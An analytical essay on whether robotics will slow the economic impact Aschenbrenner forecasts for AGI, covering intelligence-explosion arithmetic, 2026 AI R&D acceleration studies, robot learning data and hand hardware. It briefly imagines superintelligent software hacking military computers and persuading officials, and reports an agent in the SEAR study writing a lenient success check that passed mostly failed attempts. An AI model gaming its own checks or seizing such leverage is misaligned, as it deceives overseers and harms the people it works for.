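# Aschenbrenner's claim that robotics will not long hold back AI's economic impact

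## What Aschenbrenner claims about robots

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a 165-page series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He published the essays that June and founded an investment fund for artificial general intelligence, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* recounts. A short passage answers the old objection that software cannot lay bricks or assemble engines, so a lack of good robots would hold back AI's effect on the economy. Aschenbrenner replies that this might delay the effect by a few years at most.

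Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do cognitive work at least as well as people can. Kannegieter (2024) reads Aschenbrenner's essays in much the same way, as a forecast of AI that automates complex knowledge work by 2027. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at cognitive work. Machine learning (ML) is the family of methods by which programs acquire skills from data, and an automated AI researcher is an AI system that does the whole job of an ML researcher on a computer. Once AI does AI research, each improvement may speed up the next, and the rapid progress that would result is called an intelligence explosion. A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits the whole process, however plentiful the other inputs are. People who raise the objection about robots think physical labour is a bottleneck.

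### Two claims, one of which needs no robots

In the second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner makes two claims about robots that readers often confuse. The first is that the intelligence explosion can happen without robots. The second is that once superintelligence exists, robots will not hold back its effects on the physical world for long.

Aschenbrenner argues that an intelligence explosion doesn't require robots because AI researchers do their work on computers. They read papers, think of ideas, write code to test them, look at the results and start again. AI could therefore automate this one job while people still go to human barbers and "robotics might not yet be worked out".

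Aschenbrenner's claim about the physical world depends on his claim about research, because he expects automated AI researchers to speed up robotics. Without them, robots would improve at whatever pace human engineers manage. The claim about research doesn't depend on robots, since the intelligence explosion could still take place inside data centres even if robots needed another thirty years of hard engineering.

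He also thinks AI could have some physical effects without robots. Superintelligent software could break into military computers, persuade officials, or pay people to do physical work. Slow progress in robotics could still delay factory production, construction, laboratory work, and the economic growth he expects from them.

### The argument and its support

The reasoning about robots takes up only a few short paragraphs. Laid out as premises, it runs:

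1. Robot hardware is "well on its way to being solved".
2. What remains is mainly a problem of ML algorithms. Language models could learn from the whole internet, while no dataset of that size exists for robot actions, so robots need cleverer training methods.
3. AGIs, running in the hundreds of millions, will be excellent AI researchers.
4. So even if people have not solved the ML problem by the time AGI arrives, the AGIs very likely will.

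Aschenbrenner gives a full argument only for the premise about AGIs as researchers, and it takes up most of the chapter. He first estimates how many people the AGIs would equal. He assumes tens of millions of AI chips by 2027, at about a dollar per chip-hour. At the 2024 price of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, a dollar bought some 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that rate, the chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that output matches nearly 200 million people thinking day and night. He halves the number to leave chips free for experiments, and expects the remaining 100 million to work at 10 and later 100 times human speed.

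Aschenbrenner expects this enormous workforce to speed up progress in algorithms only tenfold, fitting a decade of progress into a year. He doesn't expect more because testing ideas takes computing power, and the new researchers would have no more of it than the old ones. He thinks they would use it ten times better, by avoiding bugs, choosing experiments more carefully and running many small trials before any large one. He reports a good counterargument from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but add little to the progress of the leading labs, which suggests that computing power matters more than researchers do. Aschenbrenner answers that most of those academics were working on other topics, lacked the labs' accumulated know-how, and could not copy themselves or think at a hundred times normal speed.

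Aschenbrenner offers no comparable support for the hardware premise. He says he used to take the robot objection seriously and changed his mind, but he names no robot, component, price or test that changed it. Elsewhere in the chapter, he imagines robot technicians moving at ten times human speed or more, which would require much more of motors and joints than today's work does.

He does give a reason for the premise about algorithms, the missing dataset, which sensibly explains why robots fell behind language models. But this doesn't establish that software is the main thing missing, since a robot can lack both training data and good hands.

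The final step in Aschenbrenner's argument, from excellent AI researchers to working robots, is an inference with a gap. He expects AI research to go fast because it is in effect "fully virtual" work, with few physical obstacles. Robot research is only partly virtual, because someone eventually has to run the experiment on a robot. Aschenbrenner argues at length that automated researchers could get ten times more out of scarce computing power, but he offers no similar argument about scarce robot time. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* makes the related point that AI would need robots to gather new data about the physical world before it had worked out how to build them.

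### The delay he concedes, and the dates it implies

Aschenbrenner grants that robots could lag, and he lists three causes:

- solving the ML problems
- testing in the physical world, which is "fundamentally slower" than testing in simulation
- ramping up the first production of robots, before robots can build factories themselves

He ends the list with "etc." and puts the total at "a few years", without saying how long each part would take or how far they would overlap. A large supply of cheap AI researchers would speed up the three parts by very different amounts. The researchers could work directly on the ML problems. They could help with testing to the extent that simulation can replace real trials, and Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that he expects superintelligences to move as much research as possible into simulation. They would help least with the first production run, which needs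 buildings, machine tools and people to operate them.

He gives no date for robots. He does give dates for the stages before them. In his faster version AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. He also sketches a slower one, in which the last parts of a researcher's job resist automation for a while:

| Years | What AI can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Most of an engineer's job, with blind spots elsewhere | Work goes 1.5 to 2 times faster |
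| 2027/28 | More than 90% of AI research | Progress goes at least 3 times faster |
| 2028/29 | All of AI research | Progress goes at least 10 times faster, and superintelligence follows |

If "a few years" means two to four, and the count starts at superintelligence in 2028 or 2029, robotics stops holding back AI's economic impact between 2030 and 2033. The count could start earlier, since AGIs could begin work on robotics in 2027. Either way, the dates are consistent with Aschenbrenner's remark that a century's worth of technological progress may happen in less than ten years in the 2030s.

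### From robots to economic growth

Aschenbrenner describes factories going from being run by people, as they are today, to being directed by AI with people doing the physical labour, and soon afterwards to being run entirely by swarms of robots. The middle stage matters for the question of delay because superintelligence can raise production before good robots exist, by improving designs and giving human workers better instructions. The size of that increase depends on how much knowing what to do contributes to a factory's output, and he gives no estimate.

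Aschenbrenner thinks that in the last stage the economy could grow by 30% a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with about 35 years at 2%. As precedent, he uses a table from the economist Robin Hanson in which the doubling time of the world economy falls from 860 years under farming to 58 with the spread of science and commerce, and to 15 in the industrial age.

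Why don't factories already build more factories until they cover the planet? In a footnote Aschenbrenner answers that labour is the constraint. A society can pile up machines, but with a fixed number of workers each extra machine adds less than the one before. The textbook version of this idea is the production function

$$Y = A\,K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (machines and buildings), $L$ is labour and $A$ is the level of technology. Hold labour fixed and multiply the machines by eight, and output only doubles, because the cube root of eight is two. Now let robots do the work. Robots are machines that a factory can make, so labour can grow along with capital. Eight times the machines with eight times the robot labour gives eight times the output, part of which can go into still more machines and robots. Economists' diminishing returns to capital disappear, and the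 speed of growth comes to depend on how quickly robots and factories can produce their own equivalent. This is the industrial explosion: very fast growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour.

The last three words of that definition set a demanding standard. Aschenbrenner accepts the economists' point that if machines take over 80% of the work, the remaining 20% becomes the bottleneck. He argues that AI research avoids this problem because AI can do that one job completely. That argument does not extend to an industrial explosion, which involves mining, transport, construction and repair as well as assembly. Robots that could do nine in ten factory tasks would be hugely valuable, but the supply of people to do the tenth would still limit growth.

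Aschenbrenner also allows for obstacles unrelated to what robots can do. Regulation may require human lawyers and doctors, people may prefer human nannies, and society may resist the spread of robot factories. These would slow measured growth, and he does not count them in his "few years". He expects the explosion wherever people remove such barriers, and gives military production as a case where competition could force them to. Slow GDP growth in 2033 would therefore not refute him by itself. A better test would be whether robots could by then do the work in places that allowed them.

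### How close automated AI research is in late 2026

Everything Aschenbrenner says about robots depends on AI that can do AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of that condition. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave it internal data and access to staff for about 11 weeks. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and found no bottleneck to progress.

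The direction of that finding is more certain than its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives an estimate of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, which drops to 1.4 with other labs' models included. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

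A doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger boost to research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates the size of that boost in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at about ten times, with wide uncertainty. The same reasoning would apply to robot research, which also needs scarce time on physical robots, so a huge increase in research labour could yield a much smaller increase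 in the pace of robotics.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures, including the share of AI research and development that AI performs. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story from September 2026, reports Anthropic's finding that Claude "leads" 26% of that work, up from 1% in March, and collaborates with people on more than 90% of it. Claude does not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work.

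People still contribute judgement for the most part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. It also describes an experiment close to the job Aschenbrenner has in mind. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and measured how much of the gap between a weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability they could recover. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

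Aschenbrenner's forecast for AI research is holding up well when judged by his slower schedule. He expected work to go 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026/27, and METR estimates that progress as a whole is already around twice as fast. The next stage of the schedule, in which AI does more than 90% of the research, is still some way off. At one lab, Claude leads about a quarter of the research under human supervision.

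## Whether AI researchers could solve robot learning and its data shortage

An automated AI researcher could ease the shortage of robot data by collecting data faster or by finding a training method that needs less of it. How much either would help depends on how robots learn today.

### How a robot foundation model is trained

A robot foundation model is one large neural network, trained on many tasks, that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence built one of the leading examples. The full recipe for such models has four steps:

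1. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text what a fridge door looks like and what "open" means. For π0.7 they used Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).
2. They train it on recorded movements. Each example pairs camera images, joint positions and an instruction with the movements that followed. An attached network of 860 million parameters learns to produce the next 50 movement commands, about a second's worth on most of the robots.
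3. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further on demonstrations of one task.
4. The robot practises the task by reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens the behaviour that led to success.

In the second step, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

where $a$ stands for the recorded movements over the next $H$ time steps, $o$ for recent images and joint positions, and $C$ for the instruction. The network scores better the more probable it makes the movement in the recording. This is imitation, and nothing in the formula measures whether the task succeeded, so clumsy recordings normally produce a clumsy robot.

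Physical Intelligence got around this by adding labels for speed, quality and mistakes to $C$. The company could then train the model on failed attempts too, and prompt it for fast attempts of the highest quality when running the robot. The training data included recordings from earlier specialist models trained with reinforcement learning. π0.7 matched them at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, without any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning of its own.

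### What each source of data lacks

Robot learning is short of recorded movements because nobody produces robot commands as a by-product of daily life, the way people produce online text.

The most direct remedy for the data shortage is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records data from its cameras and motors. Every hour of data takes an hour of a skilled person's time and an hour on a robot. Generalist, a company that builds robot foundation models, says the recorded movements tend to be slow and awkward because operators cannot feel forces, have a poor view and work with a delay.

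Generalist instead gives people low-cost wearable devices that record them as they work. It trained its GEN-1 model, released in April 2026, on more than half a million hours of these recordings, without a pretrained vision-language model or any robot data. After further training on about one hour of robot data per task, GEN-1 averaged 99% success on a selection of simple tasks, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GEN-0, and 19% for a model without pretraining. It did not reach 99% on some other tasks that Generalist tried. Because the wearable recordings don't include the robot, the model has to learn both a new body and a new task from the same hour of robot data.

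Internet video is far more plentiful. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in his *Science Robotics* editorial *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, much of it of people cooking, folding and stacking things. Flat video doesn't show the exact path of a hand through space, and he doesn't expect computer vision to recover it in the foreseeable future.

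Simulation could supply unlimited data, including the motor commands, but skills learned in simulation can work less well on a real robot, a problem called the simulation gap. Goldberg says simulated training works well for flying, walking and even backflips. Handling objects is harder because it depends on small, changing contacts between edges, slight bending of materials, and friction that varies with microscopic features of a surface. Engineers can hardly measure these things, let alone model them. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

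### Goldberg's 100,000 years, updated

Goldberg objects that robots have far less training data than large vision-language models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train those models, while the largest teleoperation dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of data. At that rate of collection, he writes, a robot with a dataset the size of ChatGPT's would be ready in 100,000 years. He accepts that training on enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but doubts that it will do so soon.

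The extrapolation assumes that data collection never speeds up, but it has sped up a great deal. GEN-1's half a million hours equal 57 years of continuous recording (at 8,760 hours a year). Reaching 100,000 years would take about 1,750 times as much data, or roughly 11 doublings. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives the company's dataset as 270,000 hours in November 2025. Growth from that to half a million hours in five months implies a doubling time of about 5.6 months. At that pace, 11 doublings would take about five years and close the gap in 2031.

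That date is only an illustration, because almost any growth curve can fit two data points. Generalist was collecting more than 10,000 hours a week in November 2025, and a steady 11,000 a week would also have brought its total to half a million hours by April. At that rate, closing the remaining gap would take some 1,500 years. Generalist did say that its collection was accelerating, so the answer presumably lies somewhere in the wide range between these two estimates.

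The figures also measure different things. Goldberg's 100,000 years are time spent reading and viewing, his one year is time spent operating robots by remote control, and GEN-1's 57 years are time people spent working with their hands. There is no established way to convert between them, and no proof that robots need as much data as language models. Variety may matter more than hours. Generalist found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume, and Ai and colleagues found that removing the most varied fifth of their robot data hurt π0.7's performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

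Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are general-purpose and letting them collect data on the job. Engineers would combine learned models with older methods based on geometry and physics to make the robots reliable enough for customers to use. His examples include Waymo's robot taxis and Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. Human operators help when a machine drops a package. This approach produces both real-world data and revenue, but data from sorting parcels contains little about wiring or plumbing, and it accumulates only as fast as companies can build and deploy the robots.

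### Learning new tasks from little data

Results from 2026 suggest that robots can reuse what they have learned more widely than the hours of training data alone would indicate. Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 folded shirts with 80% success on a pair of heavy industrial arms called UR5e, although the company had never recorded laundry folding on them and had recorded it mostly on small, light arms. Ten expert teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of experience but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms, managed 80.6%. The model also changed its technique, gripping the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the smaller robot had tilted the gripper.

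Long, unfamiliar tasks went less well. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the job but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and the team could then train a planner on those spoken instructions to replace the person, without recording any new movements. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% for tasks in the training data and 60–80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They also admit that it is hard to establish whether a task is new when the dataset is so large. After a long search for the source of the air-fryer skill, the team found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related data from an outside dataset.

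GEN-1.5, from August 2026, needs even less data per task. In Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model is given a single demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds long, in its 30-second memory and then attempts the task with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks, and 83% after ten small training updates on five minutes of demonstrations per task. IoT Tech News (2026) reports that the tasks were short and simple, such as stacking two cups or opening a book cover. Skills learned from one demonstration were also more brittle than those learned through fine-tuning.

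A demonstration recorded in a simulator also worked, although GEN-1.5 had never trained on simulated data. The simulation only had to show what the task was, because the model had already learned about contact from the real world. This avoids part of the gap between simulation and reality.

Sample efficiency means how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. GEN-1.5 looks impressive by that measure because it learns from seconds of data, but it can do so only after more than eight months of pretraining. Developers now need one large stock of data that serves all tasks, instead of a large set for each task. This is a real economic gain because they pay for the stock once, but a 59% success rate is still far too low for a factory.

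### AI agents as robotics researchers

AI agents already do some of this research. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) put coding agents (language models that write and run programs) in charge of eight two-armed robot stations. The agents read papers, changed the training code, ran experiments on the robots and copied successful methods from one another. They reached 99% success on tasks such as inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie, with up to eight retries allowed per attempt. People had first helped the agents build an automatic way to reset each scene and check the outcome.

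Adding robots sped up the research, but less than proportionally. Going from one robot to eight cut the time to learn to push a T-shaped block into place from about five hours to two, and the time to learn pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The robots were idle for more of the time in the larger team, partly because the agents were busy reading each other's work.

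In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in October. On a real two-armed robot, agents had up to 12 hours to practise each of five tasks and write a control program. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on scenes that a person had set up. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70%, GPT-6 Astra 41% and Claude Opus 5 36%. Six practice runs had ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of the six resulting programs handled all ten test scenes. During practice, the agents reset the scenes themselves and rarely created difficult starting positions.

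Most of the failures were errors of judgement. In 87 of 116 failed or partly failed outcomes, the program had stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent itself had chosen, often after a single mishap during practice. None of the scenes was physically impossible. Better AI researchers should be able to fix much of this, which favours Aschenbrenner's view.

Wang and colleagues also had an agent train an existing robot model, π0.5, in simulation. In the hardest set of tasks, the model succeeded 21% of the time on tasks with fewer than 50 successful demonstrations to learn from, and 94% of the time on those with 300 or more. Harder tasks yield fewer successful demonstrations, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of data. Still, an AI researcher using today's algorithms faces the same data shortage as a human researcher.

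Agents also struggle to tell whether a robot has succeeded. One agent in Wang and colleagues' simulations wrote its own success check, which passed 699 attempts, 91% of which had actually failed. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a November survey, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) cite a test of thirteen automatic judges in which the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. They conclude that trustworthy evidence about what robot programs do remains hard to get, even as the programs become easier to write. They also cite an October survey that found no independently verified case of robots recursively improving themselves.

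Commercial practice is similar. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual loop of collecting demonstrations, training, testing on the robot and using the failures to decide what data to collect next. One customer repeated this loop for four days to get a robot to smooth the edges of spacers used in its own assembly.

### Would a better learning algorithm be enough?

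All these systems use learning algorithms that people invented. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that today's algorithms would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy, and argues that AI would replace the algorithms. The argument goes like this:

1. An intelligence explosion takes place inside a data centre.
2. The resulting AI invents a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person. Human beings are proof that such learning is possible.
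3. The algorithm also works on physical tasks. Trained networks transfer badly between domains, but learning algorithms transfer well. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, while the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game.
4. For each job, 1,000 people wear cameras and record their screens, which yields 300 years of experience in four months.

Forethought guesses that AI would then learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year. The bigger uncertainty, in its view, is whether companies would refuse to share their data.

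GEN-1's dataset gives the second step some support. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours and can learn most manual jobs. Generalist had more than four times as many hours of recordings by April 2026, so a learner as efficient as a person might already have enough. But this comparison overstates the value of the recordings, because the 20-year-old spent those hours in their own body, choosing what to try and feeling what happened, and started with abilities inherited through evolution.

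The third step also has good precedent. π0.7 is built from a transformer, a type of network first designed for text, and its developers adapted an image generator to show the robot what each next step should look like.

The 300 years in the fourth step are years of working time. A thousand people on 40-hour weeks would record about 700,000 hours in four months, or 80 years of continuous footage. This footage of a single job would exceed GEN-1's whole dataset. Covering several hundred physical jobs would take several hundred thousand people, which would be a big but feasible undertaking. The footage would still have the weaknesses that Goldberg finds in video, so the plan depends on an algorithm that can learn by watching, as people do.

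Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* disputes the idea that robot algorithms would improve as fast as AI-research algorithms. Developers can test a better AI researcher entirely inside a computer, but they need robots, objects and time to test a better robot algorithm, and failures can be expensive. Better simulators would only partly help.

Under Forethought's approach, AI would develop a learning method on some digital tasks, check that it transfers to very different ones, and use only a few physical tasks as a further check. In Xiao and colleagues' work, all three agents solved a block-pushing task in simulation by writing and revising control programs, but two of them failed when they used the same method on the real robot. That is only one task, and agents later did well on others when they could also train neural networks, but it shows a risk for Forethought's approach,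 since a method of improvement that works in simulation can fail on a real robot.

The time needed for physical trials depends on the target failure rate and the length of the task. If a robot completes $n$ trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts therefore takes 3,000 trials without a failure. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a run with a frozen program typically took 3.8 minutes. At that length, one robot would need 190 hours, or about eight days, to complete the trials. A thousand robots could test a thousand such tasks in the same eight days, and twenty rounds of redesign would take about half a year. For a task that lasts eight hours, however, one robot would need 2.7 years for a single round.

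Inference Magazine is right that robot algorithms cannot improve as fast as a data centre can run experiments. The delay looks like months for short tasks, given a large enough fleet of robots and automatic judges much better than today's. It could be years for long tasks, or for tasks where rare failures are dangerous, unless many more robots are available for testing.

A reader's comment under the Inference Magazine article argues that a superintelligence should be able to skip most of this and pilot robots directly, since people can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours. Wang and colleagues' results give this some early support. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 41% to 88% when it controlled the robot live, looking at the scene before each command, although this test used only five scenes per task. Its typical run also took 12.8 minutes instead of 3.8. Stopping to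 think between movements works for standing a cup upright, but catching a slipping glass requires a much faster controller.

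## Whether robot bodies are already good enough

An AI controlling a robot can do only what the robot's motors and sensors allow. Aschenbrenner's premise that hardware is "well on its way to being solved" looks strongest for legs. The winning robot in Beijing's humanoid half-marathon took 2 hours and 40 minutes in 2025 and 50 minutes in 2026, almost seven minutes faster than the human record, as Physics World reports. This progress first required better motors. Sangbae Kim of MIT, who pioneered them, explains in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that people had tried reinforcement learning on robots before, but machines with conventional motors broke whenever they made a mistake. Hands are further behind, and most factory work needs them.

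### What a hand has to do

Dexterity means skilled handling of varied objects, including control of force and contact. A dexterous hand has to grip a heavy tool firmly, feel when something starts to slip, correct its force in a fraction of a second, and keep doing so thousands of times a day. The parts needed for this have to share very little space.

The part that moves a joint is an actuator, usually an electric motor with gears. A motor small enough for a finger spins fast but turns weakly. More current gives more force, but the heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, and a finger sheds heat poorly. The usual remedy is a reducer, a precision gearbox that trades speed for turning force. Ignoring friction, a reducer with gear ratio $N$ gives

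$$\tau_{\text{joint}} = N\,\tau_{\text{motor}}, \qquad J_{\text{joint}} = N^2 J_{\text{motor}}$$

where $\tau$ is turning force and $J$ is inertia, or resistance to a change in speed. A ratio of 100 makes the finger 100 times stronger, but anything that pushes back on the finger meets 10,000 times the motor's inertia. A knock can then break the gears, and their friction hides light contacts from the motor. With low-ratio gears the joint yields when pushed, and the motor's current gives a fair measure of the force, but the finger is weaker.

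Some designers put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons. This makes the hand lighter, but tendons stretch, rub and go slack, so the controller has a less accurate estimate of where the fingers are. Stiff linkages are strong and cheap, but they force joints to move together. Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off" in an IEEE Spectrum interview quoted by Lee (2026), in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*. He thinks many current designs give up reliability and ease of manufacture.

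### Robot hands in 2026

Inference Magazine makes a discouraging comparison, which predates the hands of 2026. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while the two robot hands it cites for touch had 17 and 94 sensors. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kg and the Shadow Dexterous Hand 4 kg, while an average man can lift 20 kg in each hand. Newer models have closed much of the gap in strength, at least on paper. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, collects makers' and press figures, including these (10 newtons is roughly the weight of 1 kg):

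| Hand | Independently driven joints | Stated strength | Touch sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linkerbot O30 | 20 | 30 kg rated load | None stated |
| BrainCo Revo 3 | 21 | 70 newtons of grip | Palm and fingertips |
| Wuji Hand | 20 | About 15 newtons at a fingertip | None stated |
| Xiaomi hand | 21 | None stated | 1,500 sensing points |

Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026), a trade report from a Shanghai exhibition, describes a 290-gram hand with a gripping force of 500 newtons. The drive is separate from the hand, so the weight presumably excludes the motors.

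Almost nobody outside the companies has checked such figures. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found independent or peer-reviewed measurements for only six of 33 hands. The term "fingertip force" covered six different measurements, and no two makers that reported a payload used the same test.

The number of touch sensors on a robot hand can also be a poor guide to how well it works. In one experiment that Pei cites, researchers cut the sensors on a Shadow hand from 92 to 21, and the hand kept 93% of its performance. Software makes little use of the sensors that hands already have. Of the 113 learning methods Abuelsamen reviewed, only eight used readings from touch sensors on a real hand. Automated AI researchers could work on that problem with existing hands.

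Durability is a harder problem, and Pei considers it the main constraint on hands today. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, and makers rate leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, or one to two months of such work. Heavy loads can shorten that drastically. Companies that install robots say some widely used hands break after picking up a 5 kg object about 50 times. Touch sensors may also wear out before a hand reaches its rated life. In a test of an open-source hand called ORCA, sensor wires on three fingertips snapped after about 4,500 to 7,000 grasps, less than a day's work in a warehouse.

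A robot hand that wears out quickly can still be useful, but it is expensive to run. The Wuji Hand costs about $16,000 and its maker claims it lasts more than 300,000 grasps, or roughly 5 cents a grasp. At 10,000 grasps a day, that is about $22 an hour for a robot working around the clock, which is close to a human wage and excludes the cost of the rest of the robot. At the same rate of use, a hand that cost $6,500, the price of Unitree's Dex5-S, and lasted a million grasps would cost less than $3 an hour.

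### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), argues that companies are training humanoid robots on the wrong data. Brooks is a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why it bothers when humanoids are coming. His argument runs:

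1. End-to-end learning, in which a network learns to turn input directly into the desired output, transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. In each case, engineers had first put the input into a form that captured the right signal. They split sound into short frames and frequency bands, kept neighbouring pixels together, and cut text into tokens.
2. Human dexterity depends on touch and force. In one experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. With numbed fingertips she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.
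3. Nobody has a comparable way to capture, store and replay touch. Tesla and Figure, two makers of humanoids, train on video of people's hands. Teleoperators feel little of what the robot touches, and the robot's own sensors are crude.
4. More video therefore won't produce dexterity, because the signal that matters is missing from it.

Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

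The experiment with the match only partly supports Brooks's argument. The woman did light it, using vision and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. She had relied on her fingertips all her life, whereas a robot that never had touch might learn to use other cues from the start. When a reader pointed out that a woman born without touch holds down a job, Brooks gave the example of reaching into a bag and finding the right object by feel, where vision cannot help. Lack of touch is a real limit there, and also when connecting a cable behind a panel.

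The first step shows that well-chosen input processing helped in three cases, not that learning fails without it. Designing such processing is also ML research, so Aschenbrenner's automated researchers could do it. They would still need sensors that record the right signals and last long enough to be useful.

### The Robot Olympics

Brooks illustrated his case with fifteen chores from *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a challenge that his colleague Benjie Holson had set for robot makers. Holson chose tasks that he thought would need new techniques, such as force sensing or many-fingered hands. He expected the hardest to take robot makers a year or more.

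Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported success at the hardest task in three of the five categories: going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. In the other two, the company's robots completed the second-hardest task, turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag. The company fine-tuned a version of its π0.6 model, with less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. The robots had simple two-fingered grippers and, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, no force sensors. Wrist cameras showed how the rubber fingers and the objects bent, so the model could estimate force from the images. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do.

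The robots' success rate averaged 52%, and they completed an average of 72% of the steps. These averages are useful because a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, as Newman (2026) warns in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*. But even one genuine success proves that the gripper can do the task. Failures on the same task could come from poor control or from a gripper that leaves too little room for error.

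Hardware did rule out the two remaining tasks. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era reported that its robot had peeled one by hand, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). If so, the limit was specific to that gripper, and better hardware already existed. Holson has since set harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including catching a thrown egg and hammering in a nail, that a robot can't do slowly.

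### The teleoperation test

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that people who blame the hardware are "making excuses", because today's robots are very capable when a person operates them remotely. This suggests testing a robot's body by having a skilled person operate it. If the person can do a task through the robot, the body is good enough for that task, and any remaining gap is in how the robot is controlled.

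The test can show that a body is good enough, but a failure doesn't show that it isn't, because the operator may be struggling with the controls. In one study that Pei cites, operators using a vision-based system never succeeded in wiping a whiteboard or typing. Another system, DexDirect, yielded 3 times as many successful demonstrations as one alternative and 17 times as many as another. An AI connected directly to every sensor and motor might do better than any human operator.

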